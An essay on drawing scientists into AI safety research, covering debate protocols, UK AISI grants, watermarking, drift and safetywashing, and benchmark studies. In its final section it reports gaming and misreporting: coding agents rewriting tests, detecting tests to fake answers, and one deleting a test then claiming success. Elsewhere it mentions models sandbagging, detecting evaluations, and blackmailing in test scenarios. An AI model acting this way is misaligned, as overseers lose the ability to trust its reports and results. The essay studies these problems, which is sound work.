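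*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question, with a protocol simple enough to try by hand. Suppose Alice defends a statistical assumption by saying that most of the 99 published papers on the subject support it, and she names 66 that she says do. If most of the papers don't support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false, and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about one in four, of picking a false claim.

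If Alice had said that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, a single false claim would be enough to overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it might be only one in 50. The protocol therefore lets Bob object that her argument is too fragile, and if he does, she loses immediately.

To apply this to arguments other than majority votes, Li and colleagues used a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. Bob gives each part $i$ of Alice's argument a weight $t_i \ge 0$. He chooses the weights so that any set $B$ of errors that would overturn her conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The fractional block sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total he can manage:

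$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

Bob then picks part $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$. If Alice's conclusion is false, her errors form one of these sets, so he picks a part with an error with probability at least $1/\rho$. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. With 50 papers out of 99, $\rho$ is 50.

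The judge may not be able to assess the paper Bob picks either. In that case Alice breaks up her claim about that paper, and they continue this way until they reach a simple claim after $d$ rounds. Bob's chance of exposing a false conclusion is then at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, that is 1 in 64, but running the debate 293 times with fresh random choices raises it above 99%. The judge then has to settle 293 simple claims instead of the $99^3 = 970{,}299$ at the bottom of the full argument.

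Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking for answers. Any such protocol needs a number of questions at least proportional to $\rho^d$. Alignment researchers can seldom show that a problem is finished in this way. The result also points to the next problem, which is to find something about human judgment, besides its answers, that a protocol could use.

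The translation has produced similar questions for complexity theorists, such as how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) found that this amount need only grow with the logarithm of the size of the problem, at least when the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi removed the second debater. According to Li and colleagues, this method works for some computations that tolerate a small share of wrong answers, but everyone has to fix the full computation in advance.

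### What the translation keeps and leaves out

Soundness holds against every strategy Alice could use, including ones nobody has thought of. It therefore preserves much of the concern of people worried about catastrophe, who fear that systems will deceive their overseers in new ways that experiments on current models can't rule out.

The protocol treats the human judge's answer to a simple question as correct by definition, but real people make mistakes, and UK AISI points out that their biases are highly correlated across time and between judges. If Alice hides her errors where nearly everyone makes the same mistake, running the debate 293 times won't expose them.

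The protocol also requires sturdy arguments, but UK AISI expects most real arguments to have at least one fragile point, such as the initial reading of the question, where a mistake could invalidate the rest. Even if Alice is honest and her conclusion is true, she would lose for making a fragile argument if that conclusion rests on 50 papers out of 99.

Proofs about debate usually assume debaters who play well against a judge they know, but a company has to train its debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) models debaters who don't know the judge's standards and have to learn from one verdict at a time. It constructs a case in which debaters who oppose each other can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake. This is awkward for debate, whose appeal comes from having the debaters oppose each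 other, although one constructed case doesn't show that opposition usually does harm.

Lechner and colleagues also found that, for some problems that cooperating debaters could learn with $d$ mistakes from a perfect judge, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to $d \times k$ if the judge is wrong $k$ times. Ignoring constant factors, if $d = 10$ and the judge is wrong 100 times, the debaters make 1,000 mistakes, while a comparable learner who saw the supposed right answer after every guess would make somewhat over 100.

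Their most basic objection is to the choice of complexity classes. They doubt that even superhuman AI will solve the hardest problems in NP, let alone PSPACE, and think its advantage over people will come more from facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, the translation gave the AI the wrong kind of advantage, and the theorems, though still true, may not describe the gap between judge and debater that people will face.

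A debate also settles only the questions people ask, so it doesn't restrain a system that acts without asking. Even in a debate, a system might hold back its best answers so that training doesn't reinforce them. UK AISI lists this as another open problem.

I think these omissions hurt recruitment less than they seem to, because people can turn them into further questions. Complexity theorists had left out learning, which gave learning theorists a question to work on. But someone has to notice what is missing, and that is hard for a newcomer who has only the theorem. The fractional block sensitivity paper had three authors at universities and a fourth, Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind, who had worked on both earlier protocols.

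### Money, computers and somebody to ask

UK AISI's Alignment Project tries to supply all of this. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million, and universities, non-profits and companies could apply. Grants typically ran from £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing from Amazon Web Services. UK AISI invited applications from people "just beginning to explore" the subject and gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. This addresses part of Myers's complaint that funders pay scientists to do research but almost never to change direction.

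The grant notice describes systems that people cannot "fully understand or control, with profound implications for global safety and security", but doesn't mention extinction. The UK government's announcement of the awards, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, is more optimistic. It presents alignment largely as a way to build public trust, so that people will adopt AI that speeds up medical scans and creates jobs. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains to readers already in AI safety that the institute chose areas it thinks their community underrates.

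In August 2025 Geoffrey Irving, by then at UK AISI, also tried to recruit people through a forum for users of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In his invitation, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), he said he wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including some who had never worked on safety. When one user asked, "Why complexity theory?", Irving replied with links to the research agenda.

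The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. The fund had grown to £27 million by then, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average project could get around £450,000. OpenAI says its money has no influence on who is chosen.

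Some of the winners look like the people problem-first recruiters hope to attract. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, with colleagues, are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems, including what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce. But the total of 60 also includes grants to people who were already worried about AI. One funds LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's non-profit for building safer AI systems. Another pays for five researchers at the ELLIS Institute to spend two years studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them.

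UK AISI announced these awards in February 2026, so it is too early to judge the research or to know what the recruits will do when the funding ends. UK AISI promised another round that summer but now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The NIH's winners quickly drifted back toward their old subjects, and a gap in funding could lead these recruits to do the same.

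Two American funders have made similar offers on a smaller scale. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, partly with money from Open Philanthropy. The NSF asked academic researchers for ways to establish, with high confidence, that a system containing machine learning is safe. An engineer could work on that problem without any view on extinction. The first awards totaled about $10.9 million for 11 projects. In early 2025, Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder that also backs the Alignment Project, announced $10 million for 27 projects in the science of AI safety. As with the British grants, it is unclear from the number of awards how many of the researchers would have worked on safety anyway.

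Publication is the easiest part to arrange for problems like these, because a theorem about provers and verifiers is respectable academic work whatever its purpose. The 2023 debate protocol appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading venue in the field. A PhD student who needs papers probably cares more about the chance to publish there than about a sponsor's enthusiasm.

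### Scott Aaronson at OpenAI

Good funding and excellent colleagues don't help much if nobody has found a question to work on. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI for a year and stayed for two. He had explained beforehand that the importance of the subject wasn't enough to draw him in. He wanted problems where mathematics or an experiment could show him he was wrong.

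Aaronson's official task was to find out what complexity theory could contribute to AI safety. He recalls that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, would listen politely to his concrete projects and then ask for the mathematical definition of goodness, or of an AI that loves humanity. Aaronson said he would keep thinking about it, but found it hard to make progress on such a large question. It expressed a worry, but had not yet been turned into a problem a scientist could start on.

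His best-known result from that time concerns a much smaller problem, how to tell whether a language model wrote a given text. A model assigns each possible next word $i$ a probability $p_i$, and ordinarily a program draws one at random. In Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the program picks the word with the largest

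$$r_i^{1/p_i}.$$

Suppose one word has probability 0.8 and gets the number 0.5, while another has probability 0.2 and gets 0.9. Their scores are $0.5^{1.25} \approx 0.42$ and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the program picks the second. To anyone without the key, the numbers look random, and each word still turns up as often as it should. But the chosen words tend to have high numbers, and over a long enough text, someone with the key can see that they are too high to be due to chance.

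Aaronson's watermarking work is an excellent example of putting a problem into terms a scientist can work with, with a clear definition of success and a proof, but it was less successful in practice. OpenAI built a prototype but held it back, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that the company feared losing users. Aaronson acknowledged that people could remove the watermark by having another model paraphrase the text. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues argued in 2023 that, under plausible assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark of this general kind without spoiling the text. A watermark might help a teacher spot an AI-written essay or a website spot propaganda, but it would do little about a system that pursues aims of its own.

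Aaronson continued to bring other people in. Jiawei Li, one of two lead authors on the fractional block sensitivity paper, is also at Austin and is funded by a grant Aaronson holds from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It is hard to know how much Aaronson's time at OpenAI contributed to that paper, since Li also had a co-author who had been working on debate for years and could tell him which problem was open.

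## How does recruited work drift away from catastrophic risk, and how much has drifted?

Suppose the physicist takes a grant and starts on her error bound. Five years later, she could have many papers on AI safety that wouldn't help anyone prevent a catastrophe, without having misled anybody. Perhaps a less important version of the problem kept producing results while the more important one didn't. Perhaps she avoided the harder version without quite noticing. She might have gone back to her old subject and rewritten her papers' introductions to mention safety. Or she might be right that her work counts as safety, because people now use the word for work on almost any harm that software can do.

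### Alice leaves and Bob stays

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accuses most AI safety researchers of "streetlighting", like a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth takes it as given that streetlighting is widespread and links to earlier arguments for it, so the post is more useful as an account of how drift could happen than as evidence of how much has happened.

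The account starts with two imaginary researchers who have just finished computer science degrees. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate. After a few months he has some small results to show, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but it is much harder for them to tell whether his work makes human survival more likely.

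This effect can be strong. In a hypothetical group of 100 newcomers, 50 work on problems like Alice's and 50 on problems like Bob's. Each year, 80% of those on the hard problems give up or lose their funding, compared with 20% of those on the easy ones. After two years, 2 people still work on hard problems and 32 on easy ones, so 94% of those remaining do easy work, although nobody decided that it was better.

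This model also doesn't imply that easy work is worse, and Wentworth admits that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Debate is an imperfect example of streetlighting too, because researchers have proved guarantees about it that hold against every strategy a dishonest system could use. But debate's clear definitions and steady results, which make it a good subject to offer a complexity theorist, would keep Bob in the field whether or not his work mattered.

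Wentworth thinks AI companies filter ideas in a similar way. Suppose a chief executive wants to build powerful AI before anyone else and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is far too hard for racing to be acceptable. Another has views that might permit racing if interpreted loosely. He adopts the more convenient views, and his staff end up with an even more convenient version. A scientist who joins the company will have plenty of colleagues and computers for whatever research those views recommend.

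### Carol turns away

Selection works on people who have already chosen a problem, but Wentworth thinks that newcomers also tend to back away from hard problems before they have properly started. Carol, a third imaginary researcher, is reading about eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. In an extreme case, nobody could detect the failure, so nobody could improve a solution by watching it fail. Carol briefly wonders whether anyone could manage without accurate sensors, but she sees nowhere to begin and within seconds goes back to something easier.

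Carol justifies her work afterwards, if at all. She may say that solving a simplified version of the problem is still useful progress, or that her methods only need to work on near-term AI and that this AI will then help with the harder problem. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about the question at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

The same thing could easily happen to the physicist. Suppose her bound assumes that a network behaves the same in a test as in use. An alignment researcher points out that a capable model might detect the test and behave better during it. She spends an afternoon on the problem, has no idea what mathematics would apply, and keeps the assumption. Her paper and her next four each mention it in a sentence about limitations.

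It is hard to tell how common this is. Carol's justifications are often good, since scientists routinely solve a simplified problem on the way to the real one. For example, the 2018 debate protocol demanded far too much of an honest debater, and later researchers improved it. Wentworth expects people who lose the argument over one justification to find another, but a researcher with several good reasons would look much the same. A reviewer disliked this part of the post most and called it "armchair psychologizing".

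Alice, Bob and Carol are also not obviously problem-first recruits. Wentworth says most newcomers had been arriving through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of doing good and has long treated AI catastrophe as a leading concern. Many of them had presumably heard about extinction before they chose a project. If they drifted anyway, hearing about the risk first does little to prevent drift, and the post is weaker evidence against problem-first recruitment than it may seem.

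### Would physicists do better?

Wentworth blames the clubs for recruiting people who lack the skills to see a way into the hard problems. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, but not necessarily a doctorate, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He says physicists who understand the hard parts "tend to immediately see footholds". He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so that they don't pick up its habits.

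This is encouraging for anyone writing to our physicist, but Wentworth would want a different letter, because a small network and a request for an error bound would give her an easy place to start without showing her the hard part. His evidence about physicists comes largely from people like those at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and physicists who choose to attend one are probably unusual. Separation would also leave newcomers with fewer experienced co-authors like the one who helped with the fractional block sensitivity paper.

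One reviewer said the post got several checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of people at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. Only about a fifth of recent MATS participants had been undergraduates, and around half of those it accepted were working professionals.

The same reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability". Suppose a hard problem is worth 100 points and a researcher has a 1 in 500 chance of solving it, while an easier problem is worth 2 points and has a 1 in 4 chance. Working on the hard problem is then worth 0.2 points on average and working on the easier one 0.5, so Bob was right to choose the easier one. But if solving the easier problem does nothing to prevent catastrophe, the hard one is the better choice as long as there is any chance of solving it. Wentworth thinks Bob has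 made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether Bob's results are worth a little or nothing, which can't be resolved by arguing that tractable problems are generally a good choice.

Leo Gao also replied that in many fields "most work will be crap", partly because of bad incentives, and that a few people do good work anyway. This is a fair reason not to expect a very high share of on-target work from any method of recruitment. But work can be weak without being irrelevant. A bad paper on cancer is still about cancer, and somebody may correct it. Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular, so newcomers copy it. He was more positive about interpretability, which he thought might be on course to handle the core problems if researchers had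 about ten times as long as they seemed to have.

A second reviewer liked the account of people turning away from hard problems, but thought that researchers with good enough taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the problem directly. If so, a physicist who works on error bounds only because they enjoy them may still do useful alignment work.

Critics of the field also disagree about which work has drifted. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes almost the opposite complaint to Wentworth's. It criticizes the more recent research of Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2016 list, as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". The post argues that progress in deep learning has come from experiments and often from crude tricks, so progress in aligning deep learning systems probably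 will too. The two critics might therefore disagree about whether a theorem from the physicist was serious work or a waste of the physicist's talent. They could read the same 50 papers and report very different on-target shares.

### Old work under a new label

Some recruits, as Hobbhahn noticed, just relabel their existing work as alignment research. They have more reason to do so as the field attracts more money and attention.

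*Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short LessWrong post, predicted this and named it. Safetywashing means presenting work as more helpful to safety than it is, knowingly or not. Scholl took the idea from greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how much they do for the environment. For example, Chevron reportedly spends little on a butterfly preserve in California and many millions on advertising it. Another example is hotel bathroom signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Scholl guesses that these signs do a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care, but suspects that hotels would care less if water and power were cheaper.

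The AI example in the post is a company that planned to train models to operate all software that accepts commands from other programs. The company advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence", apparently because the models would collect feedback about what people want. Scholl thought the project would probably do more harm than good, but admitted knowing only what was on the company's website.

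A reader of the post gave his own career as an example. He had left a well-paid job to become a trainee working on AI policy in the European Parliament, and later decided that he had been looking for something that resembled a contribution to AI safety, without much idea of how it would make AI safer. Most of the people he talked to in AI policy seemed to him to be making the same mistake. They justified their work by its indirect benefits, such as building the field or getting into positions of influence. None of them were lying, so a funder who screened only for dishonesty would not have caught the mistake.

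Relabelling existing work as safety research can also be accurate. A statistician who has spent ten years on detecting rare events may have something to offer people who monitor AI systems, and it would be silly to make her change topics to prove her sincerity. But if she would have written the same papers without the safety grant, recruiting her has added no new research.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as Scholl's post, describes how this happens in machine learning. Researchers present work as safety research when it mostly makes models more capable, because grantmakers like safety research. Companies do the same for their image, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Papers by safety teams and famous safety researchers also tend to count as safety papers by default. The paper describes some of these as "one reframing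 and a new author list away" from looking like ordinary capabilities research.

### How much does "safety" cover?

A researcher can also drift without changing topic or exaggerating anything, if the word "safety" broadens to cover what she was already doing. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that it has broadened in two directions. The idea of concept creep comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden over time. In the 1970s, "bullying" meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker one. The term later spread horizontally, to new kinds of behaviour such as shunning a colleague at work, and vertically, to milder behaviour such as a single unintended slight.

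Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of safety has crept, taking as their starting point its meaning in safety science, the discipline behind the engineering standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Vertical creep has since added milder harms, such as chatbots that leave people anxious or lonely. Horizontal creep has added two new kinds of harm: systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages women, and existential risk.

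On this account, catastrophe is a later addition to what "safety" means. An aviation engineer could complain, by the same logic alignment researchers use, that people worried about superintelligence have taken over a respectable word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give a different history, in which people have defined "AI safety" by catastrophic harm for as long as the phrase has existed. They still oppose that definition and think the field shouldn't draw a sharp line between catastrophic and other risks. The two histories are compatible, because "safety" is much older than "AI safety". But they show that what counts as drift has to depend on what the recruiter was trying to achieve, not on what the word originally meant.

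When a recruiter wants to prevent a catastrophe but defines AI safety broadly, review committees can end up funding other work. Suppose a foundation sets aside £10 million because its trustees fear losing control of AI, but its call for proposals says only "AI safety". Reviewers receive a strong proposal on chatbots and loneliness and a weak one on models that hide their intentions, and they properly fund the strong one. The trustees may not notice the drift for years. A more specific call, like UK AISI's, makes this less likely. Yet when the same body was called the AI Safety Institute, it counted biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety.

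After the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US workplace safety agency responsible for discrimination and layoffs too.

Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good or bad overall, but they point out one benefit that would help against drift. Engineers in dangerous industries write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The more kinds of harm "safety" can refer to, the more explicitly these engineers have to state which ones they mean. A funder could ask grant applicants to state this too.

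### Do safety tests measure anything except capability?

Measuring how much drift has happened is harder than explaining how it could happen. The best-known attempt looks at benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks matter for recruits because a newcomer can start working on one immediately, and a better score is easy to publish. If a safety benchmark really measures general ability, people who work on it may be helping to make models more capable in the name of safety.

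Ren and colleagues tested this on dozens of models. They took the results of each model on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put them in a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they calculated the first principal component, $PC_1$, which is the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model $i$ is

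$$\text{score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i.$$

For 26 chat models, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores across all 12 tests, because a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others.

The last step was to compare the capabilities scores with the results of each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order in which models finish. It is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if they are opposite. For example, if five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on capability and B, A, C, E, D on a safety test, the correlation is 80%. Ren and colleagues found that the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they treated anything below 40% as low. Some of their results for chat models were:

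| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a model | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Answers that users prefer to another model's | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
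| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked general capability. These included both tests of alignment, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, because people prefer good answers and more capable models write them. A model with hidden aims could top either ranking, so what these tests measure is very different from what researchers worried about catastrophic risk mean by "alignment".

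Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. A well-calibrated weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain sees rain on 70% of those days. One common measure, the Brier score, is the sum of two parts (lower is better):

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } P(1-P),$$

where $P$ is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose a modest model is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0, and its Brier score is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. A cleverer model is always 99% confident and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is $(0.9 - 0.99)^2 \approx 0.008$, but its Brier score is only $0.008 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.10$. The overconfident model wins easily, because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that the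 Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy in chat models, while a measure based on the calibration error alone had one of 20.1%.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing methods on a single model, where the Brier score works well. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers keep such habits once a benchmark becomes popular. One bias test includes questions that mainly check reading comprehension, for comparison with the real test, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported results on those questions as a measure of safety.

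### Distinct from capability, but is it relevant?

The study measures whether a benchmark is distinct from capability, not whether it bears on catastrophe, so "about half" isn't an estimate of drift. A test of whether models prefer British spelling would probably correlate very weakly with capability, but it wouldn't be safety research. Ren and colleagues also say that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

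In the table, a benchmark's distinctness from capability does not determine its relevance to catastrophic risk. Discrim-Eval is distinct from capability and could help somebody whom a bank's software has treated unfairly, but we would learn very little from it about whether people could lose control of AI. The test of biological knowledge is plainly relevant to catastrophe, but it is closely tied to capability, with more capable models scoring as less safe.

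GPQA was meant to support experiments on scalable oversight, but Ren and colleagues count it as a capability test, which it is if one only records how many questions a model gets right. An oversight experiment would use the same questions to test whether a judge who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that might be lying. A researcher could make great progress on that without raising any model's score. The study therefore shows that GPQA scores are a bad measure of progress on oversight, but not that people who work on oversight have drifted.

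The correlations are more useful for judging what a recruit adds. If a property improves whenever companies train larger models, the companies will probably deliver it without a recruit's help, much as they would do most of the work on noisy labels. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to look for problems that will persist or get worse as models improve. This is good advice, but a trend among today's models may not continue. Models might become steadily more truthful until one is capable enough to gain by lying. The study also left out transparency and the detection of hidden functions because they had no well-established benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about interpretability, the field many physicists would join.

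### What newer studies of benchmarks found

The models in that study mostly answered questions. Later tests concern agents, which can use tools and carry out tasks, and their relationship with capability is less consistent. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe. R-Judge scores had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge under one scoring method, but only 0.16 under another that measures just how often a model correctly recognises harmless behaviour.

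R-Judge's official score turned out to be easy to game. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe scores

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records $\pi$ is 0.527, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. A recruit could publish an improvement on this benchmark just by making a model label more records unsafe.

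The benchmarks also disagreed about which models were safe. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first out of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless behaviour in R-Judge. Its good result on AgentHarm may partly reflect incompetence, because the score doesn't record refusals separately, so an agent that tries to complete a harmful task and fails can score as well as one that refuses. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 such benchmarks, also found that rankings can contradict each other depending on the benchmark used.

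On some tests, more capable models did worse. Wang and colleagues gave models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail somebody or leak information, and better-informed models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. The review of 40 benchmarks mentions several whose creators found more capable models easier to attack or more likely to misbehave on their own, though the reviewers didn't check these results. Nobody can present a larger model as safety progress on such tests, and recruits who work on them are at least not duplicating improvements that companies will get by scaling up.

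These correlations come from few models and can change a lot as researchers add more. One correlation in Wang and colleagues' study fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with twenty. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, a larger but still small sample. Neither study includes models released in 2026.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, come closer to measuring relevance. They sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how far each one looks beyond dangers that people already understand:

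- 170 test for known risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts that try to get harmful answers.
- 33 search for new forms of risks that people already expect.
- 5 cover problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually ignore.
- 2 can reveal dangers that nobody had foreseen.

Known risks can be catastrophic, and a fixed test can measure some of them, such as knowledge about biological weapons, so some of the 170 benchmarks for known risks are relevant to catastrophic risk. But only 2 of the 210 benchmarks could reveal anything unexpected, which should concern people who fear that a capable system will deceive its overseers in some new way. Yu and colleagues also found that only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity. The rest may count an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each, so a researcher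 could reduce the number of failures on such a test mostly by preventing insults.

### What 383 papers were about

Instead of tests, one can count papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers connected to 11 influential ones, including the 2016 list of concrete problems. From nearly 2,800 results they kept 383 that gave safety as a motivation and had lessons beyond a single application. Then they sorted these by the risk each paper addressed. From most papers to fewest, the groups were:

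1. noise and outliers, such as mislabelled or corrupted data
2. lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing inside models
3. system misspecification, such as getting a system's requirements wrong
4. lack of control enforcement, including goals that differ from what people want
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. non-stationary distributions, where the data change over time
8. undesirable behaviour, including systems that interfere with their own reward or resist correction

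The few papers that directly discussed existential risk were in the last and smallest group.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this as support for their broad definition of AI safety. Work on noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on agents that must respect limits resembles control theory, which engineers use to keep machines stable. If the public believes that AI safety is only about extinction, people who find extinction implausible may resist sensible safety measures. A broader field could attract more people and money, and newcomers might bring new ideas about existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to downplay that risk.

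A recruiter worried about catastrophe could find the same list discouraging. The largest group includes noisy labels, which companies have plenty of reason to work on anyway, while the smallest includes systems that resist correction. If this is what people do when they work on "AI safety", then recruiting more of them under that name will mostly produce more papers on problems like noisy labels.

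The list supports this reading less than it seems to. A good deal of the work that matters to researchers worried about catastrophic risk is outside the smallest group, so that group's size doesn't show how much work is relevant to them. Interpretability is classed under monitoring, for example, and misaligned goals under control enforcement. The search terms probably also enlarged the group on noise. Statisticians called methods "robust" if they could cope with bad data long before anyone worried about AI, and a search for that word will also find current work in that tradition. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did require papers to state a need for safe AI, but authors can meet that requirement with a sentence in the introduction.

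The review also misses much of the work most likely to be about catastrophe. Its search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and covered mainly peer-reviewed papers. It left out online forums such as LessWrong and much of what AI companies publish themselves. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. A count that included the forums and the past three years could give very different results, but nobody seems to have done one.

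Drift is a change over time, so even a perfect count of papers would not measure it. Someone who has studied outliers since 2005 and now mentions safe AI hasn't drifted, and hasn't necessarily taken a place from anyone working on catastrophic risk. Measuring drift would require following the recruits. For example, researchers could record what each of the 60 projects in UK AISI's first round promised. A few years later, judges who disagree about AI risk, such as Wentworth and a critic of mathematical proofs, could rate the resulting papers without knowing who wrote them.

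## Have the problems named in 2016 turned out to bear on catastrophic risk?

The results of UK AISI's 60 projects won't be known for years, but the 2016 list is ten years old. By now there should be some sign of whether Amodei was right to hope that work on everyday problems would help people understand longer-term dangers. Nobody can check this directly, because no AI catastrophe has happened. But we can ask whether the five problems appear in the most capable models, and whether they would be dangerous in models with more power.

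A problem can be important even if most papers about it are unimportant. For example, burglary would still be a real problem if most research on locks were about a picking method that burglars never use.

### Reward hacking

In late 2016 Jack Clark and Amodei, both then at OpenAI, described an agent that had learned to play a boat-racing game. The agent earned points for hitting targets along the course. It circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets whenever they reappeared, instead of racing. The boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, but it scored about 20% more than human players. For several years most examples of reward hacking were similarly funny and harmless.

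Researchers also measured what happens when a system optimises an imperfect measure harder and harder. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. A larger reward model stood in for the people, so that they could compare the predicted score with the "true" one. When they generated many answers and picked the one with the highest predicted score, the true score followed

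$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $d$ measures how far this selection had moved the answers from what the model would normally write, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the true score rises to 2.5 at $d = 5$ and is back at 0 by $d = 10$, though the predicted score keeps improving.

Companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, using automatic tests to check the code. A model can pass by rewriting the tests, or by writing code that detects a test and outputs the expected answer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for dishonest behaviour in 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in around 2%. One agent, which had to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test it couldn't convert and then reported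 that the conversion was complete.

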